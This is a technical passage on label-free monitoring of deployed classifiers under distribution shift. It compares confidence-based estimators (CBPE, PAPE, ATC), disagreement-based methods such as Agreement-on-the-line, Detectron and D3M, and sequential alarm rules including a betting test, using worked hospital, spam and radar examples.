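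Estimates of precision and recall can be much further off than the estimate of accuracy. Suppose deaths in the hospital double, under the label shift described earlier, so that 350 patients in 1,000 have a high result. Of these, 320 die, as do 80 of the other 650. The classifier's confidence is now too low for its predictions of death and too high for its predictions of survival. These two errors nearly cancel in the accuracy estimate.

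| | CBPE estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.8% | 89% |
| Precision | 80% | 91% |
| Recall | 90% | 80% |

A hospital that relied on the recall estimate would believe it was missing one death in ten when it was missing one in five.

### PAPE: recalibrating for the current inputs

A classifier calibrated on the reference data can become miscalibrated even under pure covariate shift, because cases with the same score may be of different kinds, and the proportions of those kinds can change. Suppose a classifier with several inputs gives an 80% probability of death to two kinds of patient, and 90% of the first kind die but only 70% of the second. If the two kinds are equally common in the reference data, the score is calibrated. If the second kind then grows to three-quarters of the patients with this score, only 75% of them die, but CBPE still uses 80%.

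Białek and colleagues designed probabilistic adaptive performance estimation, or PAPE, to correct this. It has four steps.

1. Estimate the density ratio w(x) for each reference case with a domain classifier, as for importance weighting.
2. Fit the calibration curve on the reference data again, with each case weighted by its density ratio.
3. Apply the new curve to the scores of the current cases.
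4. Average the resulting confidences, or build an expected confusion matrix from them.

In the example, patients of the first kind get a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and patients of the second kind get 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. The weighted death rate is (0.5 × 90% + 1.5 × 70%)/2 = 75%, which is correct. Unlike importance weighting, PAPE uses the weights only to calibrate the confidence scores and then averages over the current cases. Both methods assume covariate shift and overlap.

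Białek and colleagues, most of whom worked at NannyML, tested the methods on US census records. They trained classifiers on 2015 records, fitted the estimation methods on 2016 records, and estimated performance on records from 2017 and 2018. After exclusions, they had 959 combinations of data and classifier, which gave 36,675 batches of 2,000 people. They measured each method's average error in standard errors. One standard error is the typical random variation in accuracy between batches of that size, or about 0.9 percentage points for a classifier with 80% accuracy.

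| Method | Average error, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| PAPE | 0.97 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 |
| CBPE | 1.08 |
| DoC | 1.13 |
| ATC | 1.58 |
| Assuming no change | 1.62 |

Chance alone moves the accuracy of each batch, so even an operator who knew the underlying accuracy exactly would be off by about 0.8 standard errors on average. There is little room to improve on PAPE here. However, the changes in accuracy were mostly small, and assuming no change was wrong by only about one and a half percentage points on average. The averages are therefore weak evidence of how the methods cope with a serious failure.

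### When the classifier is confidently wrong

Suppose a spam filter sorts 1,000 messages a day. In the reference data, its confidence is 85% for 800 messages and 60% for the other 200. It classifies 680 of the first group and 120 of the second correctly, so its scores are calibrated and its accuracy is 80%. An ATC threshold of 0.70 fits exactly because 20% of the scores fall below it, which matches the 20% error rate.

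Spammers then start writing messages that read like ordinary office mail, and the filter passes most of them as legitimate. Its confidence is now 85% for 900 of 1,000 messages and 60% for the other 100, but it classifies only 550 of the 1,000 correctly, so its true accuracy is 55%.

| Method | What must still hold | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Average confidence equals accuracy | 82.5% |
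| DoC | The gap between confidence and accuracy is unchanged | 82.5% |
| ATC | The share of scores below the threshold equals the error rate | 90% |
| CBPE | Calibration from the reference data still applies | 82.5% |
| PAPE | Each kind of input has the same label probabilities as before | 82.5% |

All five estimates have risen while accuracy has fallen by 25 points. The PAPE figure is based on the assumption that, at each confidence level, the filter was equally accurate on every kind of reference message, so reweighting them changes nothing. The figure could easily be higher, because the reference messages most like the new spam are genuine office mail, which the filter probably classified well.

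As NannyML notes, CBPE also cannot estimate an accuracy below 50% for a two-class classifier that predicts whichever class has a probability above 50%. If the spammers improved until the filter was wrong about most messages, the estimate would still be at least 50%.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometric reason why average confidence tends to overestimate accuracy. This method estimates error as the average distance between the classifier's probabilities and its own predicted labels. No other set of labels is closer to those probabilities, so any other choice of labels would give an error estimate at least as high.

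For example, suppose a radar detector classifies each of ten echoes as a target or as clutter, such as reflections from waves. It gives clutter a probability of 90% for all ten, so the error estimated from average confidence is 10%. If five of the echoes contain targets, the actual error is 50%.

### Tests on shifted data

An estimation method's performance on data from the classifier's original source is a poor guide to its performance under shift. In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) trained separate classifiers for fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung on each of three public collections of chest X-rays. Averaged across the methods, the accuracy estimates were off by 0.7 percentage points on new images from the classifier's own collection and by five points on images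 from the other two.

The team also tested versions of ATC and DoC that build a full confusion matrix by treating positive and negative predictions separately. ATC, for instance, gets one threshold that matches precision on the reference data and another that matches the share of negative predictions that are correct. This version of ATC did best overall. CBPE estimated accuracy about as well but estimated precision badly, probably because the classifiers were poorly calibrated. The team had left out the calibration step after early trials found no clear benefit, so it did not test NannyML's full procedure.

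In a further experiment, Flühmann and colleagues added two white bars to some of the images. In 80% of the training images, the bars were present if the patient had fluid around the lungs and absent if not, so a classifier could learn to rely on them. The team then made test sets in which this pattern held less often. Accuracy fell, and the estimates fell too, but not by enough. When the team instead varied the share of patients with the condition from 5% to 95%, none of the methods estimated accuracy well.

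Three studies from 2026 measured the older methods alongside a new one, on quite different data.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise seven kinds of skin lesion and applied it to seven collections of images from other institutions. Zang and colleagues used 71 recordings of radar echoes made in different sea conditions off Yantai, China. They trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and tested each on the other 70. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used 18 sets of test images, from handwritten digits to satellite photographs, some of them artificially corrupted.

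The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The radar study grouped its tests by true error rate and weighted each group equally, so that the many easy cases did not outweigh the hard ones.

| Test | Average confidence | DoC | ATC | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 20.8 | 15.3 | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| Radar, two classes | 32.2 | 31.5 | 27.1 | 2.2 |
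| 18 image test sets | 12.3 | 12.7 | 8.5 | 6.5 |

ATC is the best of the three older methods in every row, but on the census records it was barely better than assuming no change, and DoC clearly beat it. A method's rank in one test is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on an operator's own data. In the radar tests, the older methods' errors also grew as the detector got worse, which is when an operator most needs reliable estimates.

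### Adding information that the confidence scores lack

MOVAL, software by Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, reduces these errors by calibrating each predicted class separately and averaging several calibrated estimates. Separate calibration helps because a classifier trained mostly on common classes tends to be overconfident when it predicts one of them and underconfident when it predicts a rare one, and a single temperature or threshold cannot correct both. Across all the classification tests, which included artificially corrupted photographs, MOVAL's average error was 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method.

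MOVAL's estimates of other measures remained poor, off by 16 points for recall and 24 for precision on the same tests. The team also used a different combination of estimates for each task and measure, which an operator would have to choose without labels from the new data. Calibrating by class did not solve label shift. When the test data contained only the two rarest of ten classes, the class-by-class versions of the methods were off by 21.7 points, compared with 27.0 for the ordinary versions.

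Zang and colleagues also assume that each class is as common in the current cases as in the reference data. Their method assigns labels in those proportions, choosing the assignment that best fits the classifier's probabilities. If half of the reference echoes contained targets, it labels five of the ten echoes in the earlier example "target", even though the detector gave each echo only a 10% chance of being a target. Those five are each at a distance of 0.9 from their assigned label and the other five at 0.1, which average to an estimated error of 50%. The version that did best in the tests counts the cases whose distance exceeds a threshold, much as ATC does.

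This works very well if the class proportions have not changed, which Zang and colleagues assumed in their tests. But if all the targets had left the area, the detector would be right about all ten echoes and the estimated error would still be 50%. On the 18 image test sets, estimates from a similar method called COTT were off by 6.7 points and those from ATC by 8.5, a much smaller advantage than in the radar study.

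Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, also look at how predictions spread over the classes, but without fixing the proportions in advance. They put the predicted probabilities for n cases and k classes in an n × k matrix. Their score is the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, divided by √(n · min(n, k)). With two classes, ten fully confident predictions score 1 if they are split evenly and 0.71 if they are all for the same class. Ten predictions of 50% for each class score 0.5. The score falls if the classifier becomes less confident or if its predictions concentrate in a few classes.

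Across four image benchmarks, a straight line fitted to the nuclear norm explained an average of 98% of the variation in accuracy between test sets, compared with 86% for average confidence and 89% for ATC. These figures measure how closely each score tracks accuracy, and tracking accuracy is easier than estimating it. To convert the nuclear norm into an accuracy estimate, an operator must first fit the line on labelled data with known shifts, such as deliberately blurred images. The nuclear norm also became less reliable when some classes were much rarer than others, which is normal in medicine and fraud detection.

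Li, Zhao and colleagues use a second model, CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on captioned images that can classify pictures without being trained on the task. They choose a temperature that makes CLIP's probabilities as close as possible to the classifier's, then average the two, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident. A case scores highly if the classifier's probabilities agree with this average. As in ATC, the share of low scores is the estimated error.

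Suppose a classifier is 90% confident in one of two classes. The case scores 0.78 if CLIP gives that class 80%, and 0.56 if CLIP gives it 20%. A second model can therefore reveal some of the classifier's confident mistakes, as long as it doesn't make the same ones.

The method estimated accuracy much better than average confidence did on natural variants of the CIFAR-10 photographs, with an error of 2.1 points against 11.5, but much worse on handwritten digits, with an error of 12.4 points against 2.0. Replacing CLIP's probabilities with random ones raised the method's average error over all the test sets only from 6.5 to 8.1 points, still slightly better than ATC. The information CLIP provides about the images thus accounts for only a modest part of the method's performance.

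### Estimation error and the drops worth catching

In the earlier examples, the operator wanted to catch drops of two or three percentage points. On chest X-rays from the classifier's own collection, the average estimation error was 0.7 points, which is small enough to detect drops of that size. But an operator needs the estimate most when the data have changed, as they had in the other collections, and there the average error was five points. With an error that large, a real drop of three points could easily look like no drop, or a stable classifier could appear to have become worse.

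When the data shifts, the error in the estimate often changes in a way that hides the drop in accuracy. The radar detectors, for example, could fail badly while their average confidence stayed high. A constant error would be harmless, because the operator could still detect a drop by comparing this month's estimate with last month's.

Larger drops are easier to catch. MOVAL's estimates for skin lesions were off by an average of 3.9 points, so they would usually reveal a 15-point drop, provided the new data differ in a way MOVAL was built to handle, such as coming from a different scanner or clinic. Its developers advise against relying on it if the patient population or the meaning of the labels has changed. They recommend manual review or extra labels whenever estimated accuracy falls below the acceptable level, different confidence scores give very different estimates, or the mix of predicted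 classes differs greatly from that in the reference data.

A few labels can be as informative as these estimates. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, its accuracy on a random sample of 25 labelled cases differs from its true accuracy by about five points on average, which matches the typical error of the confidence-based estimates on the chest X-rays from other collections. The labelled sample also remains valid under concept shift. If an expert can label 25 cases in an afternoon, a confidence-based estimate is mainly useful for deciding when to request those labels. It is more important when labels arrive late, as with loan defaults, because it may be the operator's only estimate of accuracy for months.

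## Detecting deterioration from disagreement between models

Confidence-based estimates fail when the classifier is confidently wrong, and a second classifier can expose some of those mistakes. If two classifiers give different answers for the same case, at least one is wrong. An operator can count these disagreements without labels, but the count misses cases where both classifiers make the same mistake.

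Suppose two spam filters each misclassify 100 of 1,000 messages. They disagree on 200 messages if they make entirely different mistakes, and on none if they make the same ones. The number of disagreements equals each filter's number of mistakes only if the filters share exactly half of their mistakes. If spammers then find a disguise that gets another 300 messages past both filters, each filter's error rate rises from 10% to 40%, but the disagreement rate doesn't change.

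### Disagreement as an estimate of error

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that how often two neural networks disagree can approximate how often they are wrong. They trained pairs of networks on the same images, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the images. On three standard image collections, the error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate, so a pair that disagreed on 10% of new images would typically have an error rate of 10% to 13%. This is surprising because networks trained on the same data would be expected to share most of their mistakes, and so to disagree much less often than they are wrong.

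They also prove that average disagreement equals average error if the networks are calibrated as a group. Suppose 80% of the networks that a training procedure can produce classify a certain kind of image as a cat and the rest classify it as a dog. Two networks picked at random disagree about it with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. If 80% of such images really are cats, a random network is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%. If only half are cats, a random network is wrong half the time, but the disagreement is still 32%.

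Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that this reasoning is circular in practice because an operator needs labels to check calibration on the current data, as with average confidence. They also found that groups of networks become less calibrated as their members disagree more, so the equality is least reliable when disagreement is high, which is when an operator would want to use it.

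Evidence is mixed on whether disagreement still matches error when the data shifts. Jiang and colleagues tested networks on pictures from seven classes in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. When networks pre-trained on a large image collection were trained on one style and tested on another, disagreement roughly matched error for most pairs of styles. The exceptions were training on photographs and testing on cartoons or sketches, and training on sketches and testing on photographs.

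### Agreement-on-the-line

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) examines how agreement within a collection of neural networks changes between the reference data and the current data. Earlier research had found that when many models' accuracy on current data is plotted against their accuracy on reference data, the points often lie close to a straight line. Baek and colleagues found that when this happens, the agreement rates of pairs of neural networks lie on nearly the same line. An operator can therefore draw the agreement line without new labels and use it to estimate a model's accuracy on current data from its accuracy on reference data.

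The line is straight only after a change of scale. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion to a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The operator fits a and b to the agreement rates of all the pairs,

Φ⁻¹(current agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(reference agreement) + b,

and uses the same a and b for accuracy:

Φ⁻¹(current accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(reference accuracy) + b.

For CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10, the agreement line had a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. A network with 90% accuracy on the reference data has Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. The line maps this to 0.89, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 81.4%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 80.6%.

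The table shows average errors, in percentage points, for ALine-D, a refined version that also uses the network's agreement with the others on the current data. The last column shows the errors from using the agreement rate itself as the accuracy estimate.

| Current data | Fit of the agreement line (R²) | ALine-D | ATC | Agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 photographs | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
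| ImageNetV2 photographs | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |
| Camelyon17 tissue images | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |

The operator can see how well the agreement line fits, and a poor fit suggests that the estimate may be poor too. Few label-free methods offer such a check. But a good fit does not rule out a change like the hospital's new treatment, because the points lie perfectly on a line when the inputs stay the same.

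The operator also needs several networks, which can be copies saved at different stages of one training run. Accuracy estimates from such copies were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. The agreement line did not match the accuracy line for random forests, linear models and the other non-neural families that Baek and colleagues tried. Banks and hospitals that use such models on tabular records therefore have little reason to trust the method.

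### Self-training ensembles

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, try to reduce shared mistakes. They train an ensemble of new models, over multiple rounds, to disagree with the deployed classifier where it is wrong.

1. Train an ensemble on the original labelled data.
2. Mark as a suspected mistake every current case on which most of the ensemble disagrees with the classifier.
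3. Give each marked case a provisional label different from the classifier's prediction, such as the ensemble's majority vote.
4. Train a new ensemble on the original data and, with a small weight, the provisional labels. Then return to step 2.

The estimated accuracy is the share of cases left unmarked at the end. Suppose the classifier is wrong about 200 of 1,000 cases. If the first ensemble marks 120 of them and nothing else, the estimate is 88%. If later rounds mark another 50, it falls to 83%, closer to the true accuracy of 80%.

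Chen and colleagues prove that this works if the ensemble satisfies three conditions. It must mostly be right where the classifier is right, and it must keep disagreeing with the classifier on the marked cases. On the mistakes not yet found, its members must either be right or disagree among themselves. The last condition is the hardest to meet. The ensemble often meets it on images of objects that never appeared in the training data, because its members make different guesses, but not on mistakes that every model learns from the training data.

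The guarantee is also fairly loose. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 20% of cases, ensemble members err on 1% of the cases it gets right and agree with it on 5% of the marked ones, and two members disagree 60% of the time on the mistakes not yet found. With a marking threshold of 75% agreement, the theorem allows the accuracy estimate to be off by about seven percentage points, however many rounds the operator runs. In experiments, the method had the best results of the methods compared across 59 tasks, and on images from wildlife cameras it cut the estimation error by at least 70%.

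### An upper bound on the error

An accuracy estimate that is correct on average can still be too high for a particular shift. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) tested ATC on 11 image benchmarks and found that it overestimated accuracy in 70% of cases. They therefore looked for an upper bound on the classifier's error.

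For the deployed classifier f and any other classifier h, they define the disagreement discrepancy Δ(f, h) as the share of current cases on which the two disagree minus the share of reference cases on which they disagree. If h were the true labelling rule, disagreeing with it would mean being wrong, so Δ would be exactly the rise in f's error. Since nobody knows the true rule on the current data, Rosenfeld and Garg train a critic, a classifier that agrees with f on the reference data as much as possible and disagrees with it on the current data as much as possible. They assume that the true rule has no larger a discrepancy than this critic. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

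R_cur(f) ≤ R_ref(f) + Δ(f, h) + √((n_ref + 4n_cur) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_ref n_cur)),

where the first two terms on the right are measured on samples of n_ref reference cases and n_cur current cases, and the last is a margin for sampling error.

Suppose f is wrong on 8% of the reference cases, and the critic disagrees with f on 3% of the reference cases and 15% of the current cases. With 1,000 cases of each kind and δ = 1%, the margin is 10.7 points, so f's current error rate is at most 8 + 12 + 10.7 = 30.7%. With 10,000 of each, the margin falls to 3.4 points and the bound to 23.4%.

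An unrestricted critic could disagree with f on every current case that differs even slightly from the reference cases, which would make the bound useless. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore allow only linear functions of either the network's internal features or its raw class scores. They argue that if every simple rule consistent with the reference labels implies a low error, it is more likely that the error is low than that the true rule is very complicated. The table shows how far each method's figure was from the true accuracy on average, and how often the true error was no higher than the method implied.

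| Method | Average distance, in points | True error within the estimate or bound |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% |
| DoC | 10.5 | 17% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% |
| Critic using internal features | 28.1 | 100% |
| Critic using raw scores | 15.0 | 99% |
| Critic using raw scores, without the margin | 8.3 | 76% |

These results exclude networks trained to give reference and current inputs similar internal representations. Such training removes the differences that allow a critic to disagree, and for these networks the bound from raw scores held only 75% of the time. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this failure from their assumption before measuring it.

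The bound is better for deciding whether a classifier is safe to use than for catching a drop of two or three points. With 1,000 cases of each kind, the margin alone is several times larger than such a drop. The bound also fails after the hospital's new treatment. The discrepancy would be close to zero, so with 10,000 patients of each kind the bound would be about 11.4%, but the true error is 16%.

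Mishra and Liu traced some of the pessimism to the region where reference and current inputs overlap. There, training rewards the critic both for agreeing with f on a reference case and for disagreeing with f on a current case that looks the same. Their method, ODD, weights each current case by a domain classifier's probability that it is current, so cases resembling the reference data count for less. In their tests with raw scores, this reduced the average distance from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the bound held for 93% of shifts instead of 99%.

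Both methods used δ = 1%, so ODD's bound failed more than six times as often as the formula allows. The formula covers only sampling error, but a bound can also fail because an assumption is false. ODD also assumes that, within the overlap, the classifier makes no more mistakes on current data than on reference data. Mishra and Liu suspect that their domain classifier sometimes overestimated the overlap.

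### Detectron

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces Detectron, which can work with as few as ten current cases because it only raises an alarm and does not estimate accuracy. It trains new classifiers to match the deployed one on the training data while disagreeing with it on the current batch. This is easy if the new cases are of an unfamiliar kind, but hard if the training data determine how to classify them.

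To prioritize agreement on the training data, Detectron gives each disagreement on a batch of n cases a weight of 1/(n + 1), so disagreeing on the whole batch counts for less than getting one more training case right. It trains up to five classifiers in turn, each on the cases where no earlier one disagreed, and records the share of the batch on which any of them disagrees. Before deployment, it does the same for 100 batches of reference cases. It raises an alarm if the current share is above the 95th percentile of the reference shares, which sets the false-alarm rate at 5% when the data have not changed. A second version compares the entropy of the ensemble's predictions, a measure of how spread out they are over the classes.

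The paper's title describes Detectron as a test for harmful shift, but its theorem shows only that a sufficiently reliable excess of disagreement implies some covariate shift. New classifiers may easily disagree with the deployed one on cases it still classifies correctly. All three shifts in the main experiments were harmful, so the reported detection rates don't show how often Detectron raises an alarm over a benign shift.

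### D3M

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* introduces D3M (disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring). The method aims to raise the same kind of alarm as Detectron without training anything during deployment. It has three stages.

1. **Training.** The classifier is a neural network with a Bayesian last layer. For each input, this layer produces a normal distribution over the raw score of each class, where an ordinary network produces a single score. Averaging the resulting class probabilities gives the classifier's prediction.
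2. **Calibration.** D3M takes a batch of m reference cases that the network has not seen. For each case it samples raw scores, converts them to probabilities and draws a label at random from those probabilities. It then computes the share of the batch on which the drawn labels differ from the classifier's predictions. It repeats the draw 5,000 times and keeps the highest share, the maximum disagreement rate. Doing this for 1,000 batches gives 1,000 such rates.
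3. **Deployment.** D3M computes the maximum disagreement rate for m current cases in the same way. At a significance level of 0.10, it raises an alarm if the rate reaches the 90th percentile of the stored ones.

Suppose the classifier is 95% confident about each of ten reference cases. Each drawn label then has a 5% chance of differing from the prediction. If labels for all ten cases are drawn 5,000 times, the highest number that differ in any one draw is usually four. At 80% confidence, it is usually seven.

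The example also shows that D3M misses confident mistakes, as the estimates in the previous section do. D3M draws each label separately, so at the usual temperature of 1, the chance that a label differs from the prediction is one minus the classifier's confidence. The alarm therefore depends on the same confidence scores as those estimates.

The developers tested D3M on three known harmful shifts. The Camelyon17 classifier learned from images of lymph-node tissue, some showing cancer, from three hospitals and then received images from another hospital. The UCI Heart Disease classifier learned from patients in Cleveland and Hungary and then received patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The third shift was from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1. The table gives the share of batches that set off an alarm and, for D3M, the standard deviation across ten runs. The last column comes from Ginsberg and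 colleagues.

| Data | Cases per batch | D3M | Detectron | Detectron, entropy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 0.89 ± 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| | 20 | 0.93 ± 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | 50 | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| UCI Heart Disease | 10 | 0.38 ± 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| | 20 | 0.25 ± 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| | 50 | 0.69 ± 0.33 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 0.40 ± 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
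| | 20 | 0.45 ± 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| | 50 | 0.74 ± 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

D3M's results on the tissue images are close to Detectron's, but the comparison gives D3M an advantage. The D3M figures are for a significance level of 0.10, while the Detectron figures match those that Ginsberg and colleagues had published for a level of 0.05. A test that allows twice as many false alarms should detect more. The D3M paper also leaves out Detectron's entropy version, which performed better on the heart data.

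On the heart data, D3M's results varied so much that two hospitals following the same procedure could get very different monitors. Larger batches help, and with 200 cases per batch, D3M detected at least 99% of the shifted batches in all three tests.

An operator may also do worse than the table suggests. The developers chose settings partly by how well those settings detected the shifts in the test, which an operator cannot do for a shift that has not happened yet. They also counted only runs with a false-alarm rate below 0.10 on fresh reference data, and repeated the training until they had ten such runs. An operator can copy this step, since it needs no shifted data. Even a monitor that passes with a rate near 0.10 would raise about five false alarms a year if it tested one batch a week.

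### D3M on hospital records

The most relevant test used the records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. The task was to predict death within 14 days, as in the Toronto study. The developers tested batches of 200 patients at a significance level of 0.05 and compared a benign shift with a harmful one.

The benign shift was the passage of time. The classifier learned from patients admitted before 2018 and then received later patients in half-year groups through the end of 2021. The share of patients who died rose from 3.5% in the second half of 2019 to 4.5% in the first half of 2020. The classifier's performance barely fell. D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the comparison methods did.

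To create the harmful shift, the developers trained a classifier only on patients aged 18 to 52 and replaced more and more of the test patients with people over 85. The classifier's performance clearly fell, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best other method.

The test over time is the more informative of the two, because a monitor that reacted to every change in the inputs would have done badly on it. The age test is easy, since any comparison of the patients' ages would reveal the shift, and the other methods also detected it. Some of the drop in accuracy may also come from the death rate, which rose from 0.8% in the youngest group to 7.8% in the oldest. A classifier that predicted survival for everyone would fall from 99.2% to 92.2% accuracy. The study did not include a harmful change as subtle as the benign one, which would have been a harder test.

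### What each method needs at run time

D3M's main advantage is practical. It suits hospitals that cannot keep patient records on the machine that runs the classifier, or that do not want software to train new models unattended.

| Method | Result | Stored data | Work for each new batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple disagreement | Accuracy estimate | None | Predictions from two networks |
| Agreement-on-the-line | Accuracy estimate | Accuracy and agreement rates on reference data | Predictions from several networks, then fitting a line |
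| Self-training ensembles | Accuracy estimate and a list of suspected mistakes | Training data | Training several ensembles |
| Critic bound and ODD | Upper bound on error | Reference data | Training linear critics, and for ODD a domain classifier |
| Detectron | Alarm | Training data | Fine-tuning up to five classifiers |
| D3M | Alarm | 1,000 disagreement rates | One forward pass per case, then random sampling |

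A forward pass is the calculation a network performs to make a prediction, so D3M adds little computation when the classifier is in use. Most of its computation happens earlier, during the search for settings that work. D3M also requires a neural network with the special last layer. Detectron can monitor decision trees, which are common for tabular records and quick to retrain, and it may be the better choice for a bank that has its training data available.

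### The assumptions behind D3M's guarantees

The D3M paper states that the method is proven to detect harmful shifts and to resist alarms over benign ones. The proofs in Appendix A are for an idealised version with two classes and a labelling rule that never changes, so they don't cover concept shift. The idealised version finds the classifier that disagrees most with the deployed one on the current batch, among all classifiers that are about as accurate as the deployed one on the reference data. The real D3M replaces this search with random labels, which need not come from any accurate classifier.

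Even the idealised version tests for disagreement, so the proof must link disagreement to harm, which Lemma A.1 is supposed to do. The lemma requires the disagreement between the deployed classifier and some equally good alternative to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the classifier's error on the reference data and κ is an upper bound on the total variation distance between the reference and current input distributions. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs.

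The inputs on which two classifiers disagree are one such set, so disagreement can never rise by more than κ, a limit the lemma's proof also uses. If κ is 0.3, the lemma requires disagreement to rise by at least 0.6, but it can rise by at most 0.3. The lemma's condition therefore cannot hold for any real shift, and the lemma does not establish that an alarm means accuracy has fallen. The paper's guarantee against false alarms does not establish this either, because the paper defines a benign shift as one that creates no extra disagreement. So the guarantee does not cover a shift that creates disagreement while the deployed classifier stays correct.

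Inferring a rise in disagreement from a fall in accuracy is sounder than the reverse. If accuracy has fallen and the labelling rule is unchanged, the true rule is an accurate alternative that now disagrees with the classifier more often, as long as it belongs to the class of models under consideration. However, D3M compares only the maximum disagreement before and after the shift, which may not rise. Suppose the classifier and its alternatives each have an error of 10% on the reference data, so that an alternative can disagree with the classifier on up to 20% of cases. If the classifier's error then rises to 18% and no alternative disagrees with it on more than 20% of the current cases, the maximum is no higher than before.

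Theorem A.6 shows that in this situation the detection rate stays of the same order as the false-alarm rate, however many cases the operator collects. The developers suggest starting with a more accurate classifier, which leaves less room for disagreement on the reference data.

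## When an alarm should fire

The operator needs a rule to turn an accuracy estimate or a disagreement rate into an alarm. Besides the tolerance, the rule needs a statistic to track, such as the error rate on labelled patients; a window of cases to calculate it from, such as the last 200 or every case since deployment; and a threshold at which the alarm goes off. The hospital's reference error is 8%, so a tolerance of two percentage points gives a limit of 10%. An alarm that went off whenever the measured error passed 10% would often be false, because a small group of patients can contain many mistakes by chance.

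### Three kinds of false-alarm guarantee

The operator can limit false alarms in three ways. Each definition assumes that the risk stays within tolerance throughout.

| Guarantee | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Per-test rate | The chance that one test raises an alarm is at most α | 5% for each daily test |
| Average run length | The average time to the first alarm is at least A | At least 1,000 days |
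| Lifetime probability | The chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ | 5% over the whole deployment |

D3M's rule, which compares each batch with a quantile of stored disagreement rates, controls only the false-alarm rate of each individual test. If a hospital runs an independent test every day, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 90 days is 1 − 0.95⁹⁰, or 99%. On average, the first comes after 20 days.

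False alarms accumulate more slowly when tests reuse earlier cases than when the tests are independent, but they still accumulate. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a standard confidence bound that is wrong 10% of the time when used once. When they recomputed it as new cases arrived, the chance that it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

The simplest fix is to divide the false-alarm allowance among the tests, which gives each of 90 daily tests a rate of 0.056%. If each test uses 100 labelled cases and the error limit is 10%, it then takes 22 mistakes in a day, instead of 16, to trigger an alarm. If the deployment has no end date, the allowances have to keep shrinking. In the simulations, bounds corrected this way were looser at every sample size than bounds designed for continuous monitoring.

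A monitor can also meet a target average run length when most of its runs are very short. Cao describes a monitor that usually raises an alarm at the very first case and otherwise runs a test with a much higher threshold. If it alarms at once 99% of the time and uses a threshold 100 times higher the rest of the time, it still meets the target because a few very long runs pull up the average.

The right guarantee depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm takes the classifier out of use, the hospital may want a low probability of ever raising a false one. If it only prompts staff to check 200 predictions, an occasional false alarm does little harm, so a long average run length is enough.

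### The betting test

A betting test lets the operator check after every labelled case without exceeding a chosen lifetime probability. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, apply it to deployed models. The operator starts with evidence of 1 and multiplies it after each case by

1 + λ(loss − τ),

where the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction, τ is the limit, and λ is the stake, a number between 0 and 1/τ that the operator chooses before seeing the label. With τ = 0.10 and λ = 2, each mistake multiplies the evidence by 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8 and each correct prediction multiplies it by 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. The alarm goes off when the evidence reaches 20. Five mistakes among the first 14 patients are enough, since 2.8⁵ × 0.8⁹ is about 23.

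The threshold of 20 gives a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most 5%. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair, and no rule for when to stop can raise the average evidence above 1. If the evidence reached 20 in more than 5% of deployments, an operator who stopped there would have average evidence above 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. At lower error rates, the average factor is below 1, so false alarms are rarer. A threshold of 1/δ limits the lifetime false-alarm probability to at most δ.

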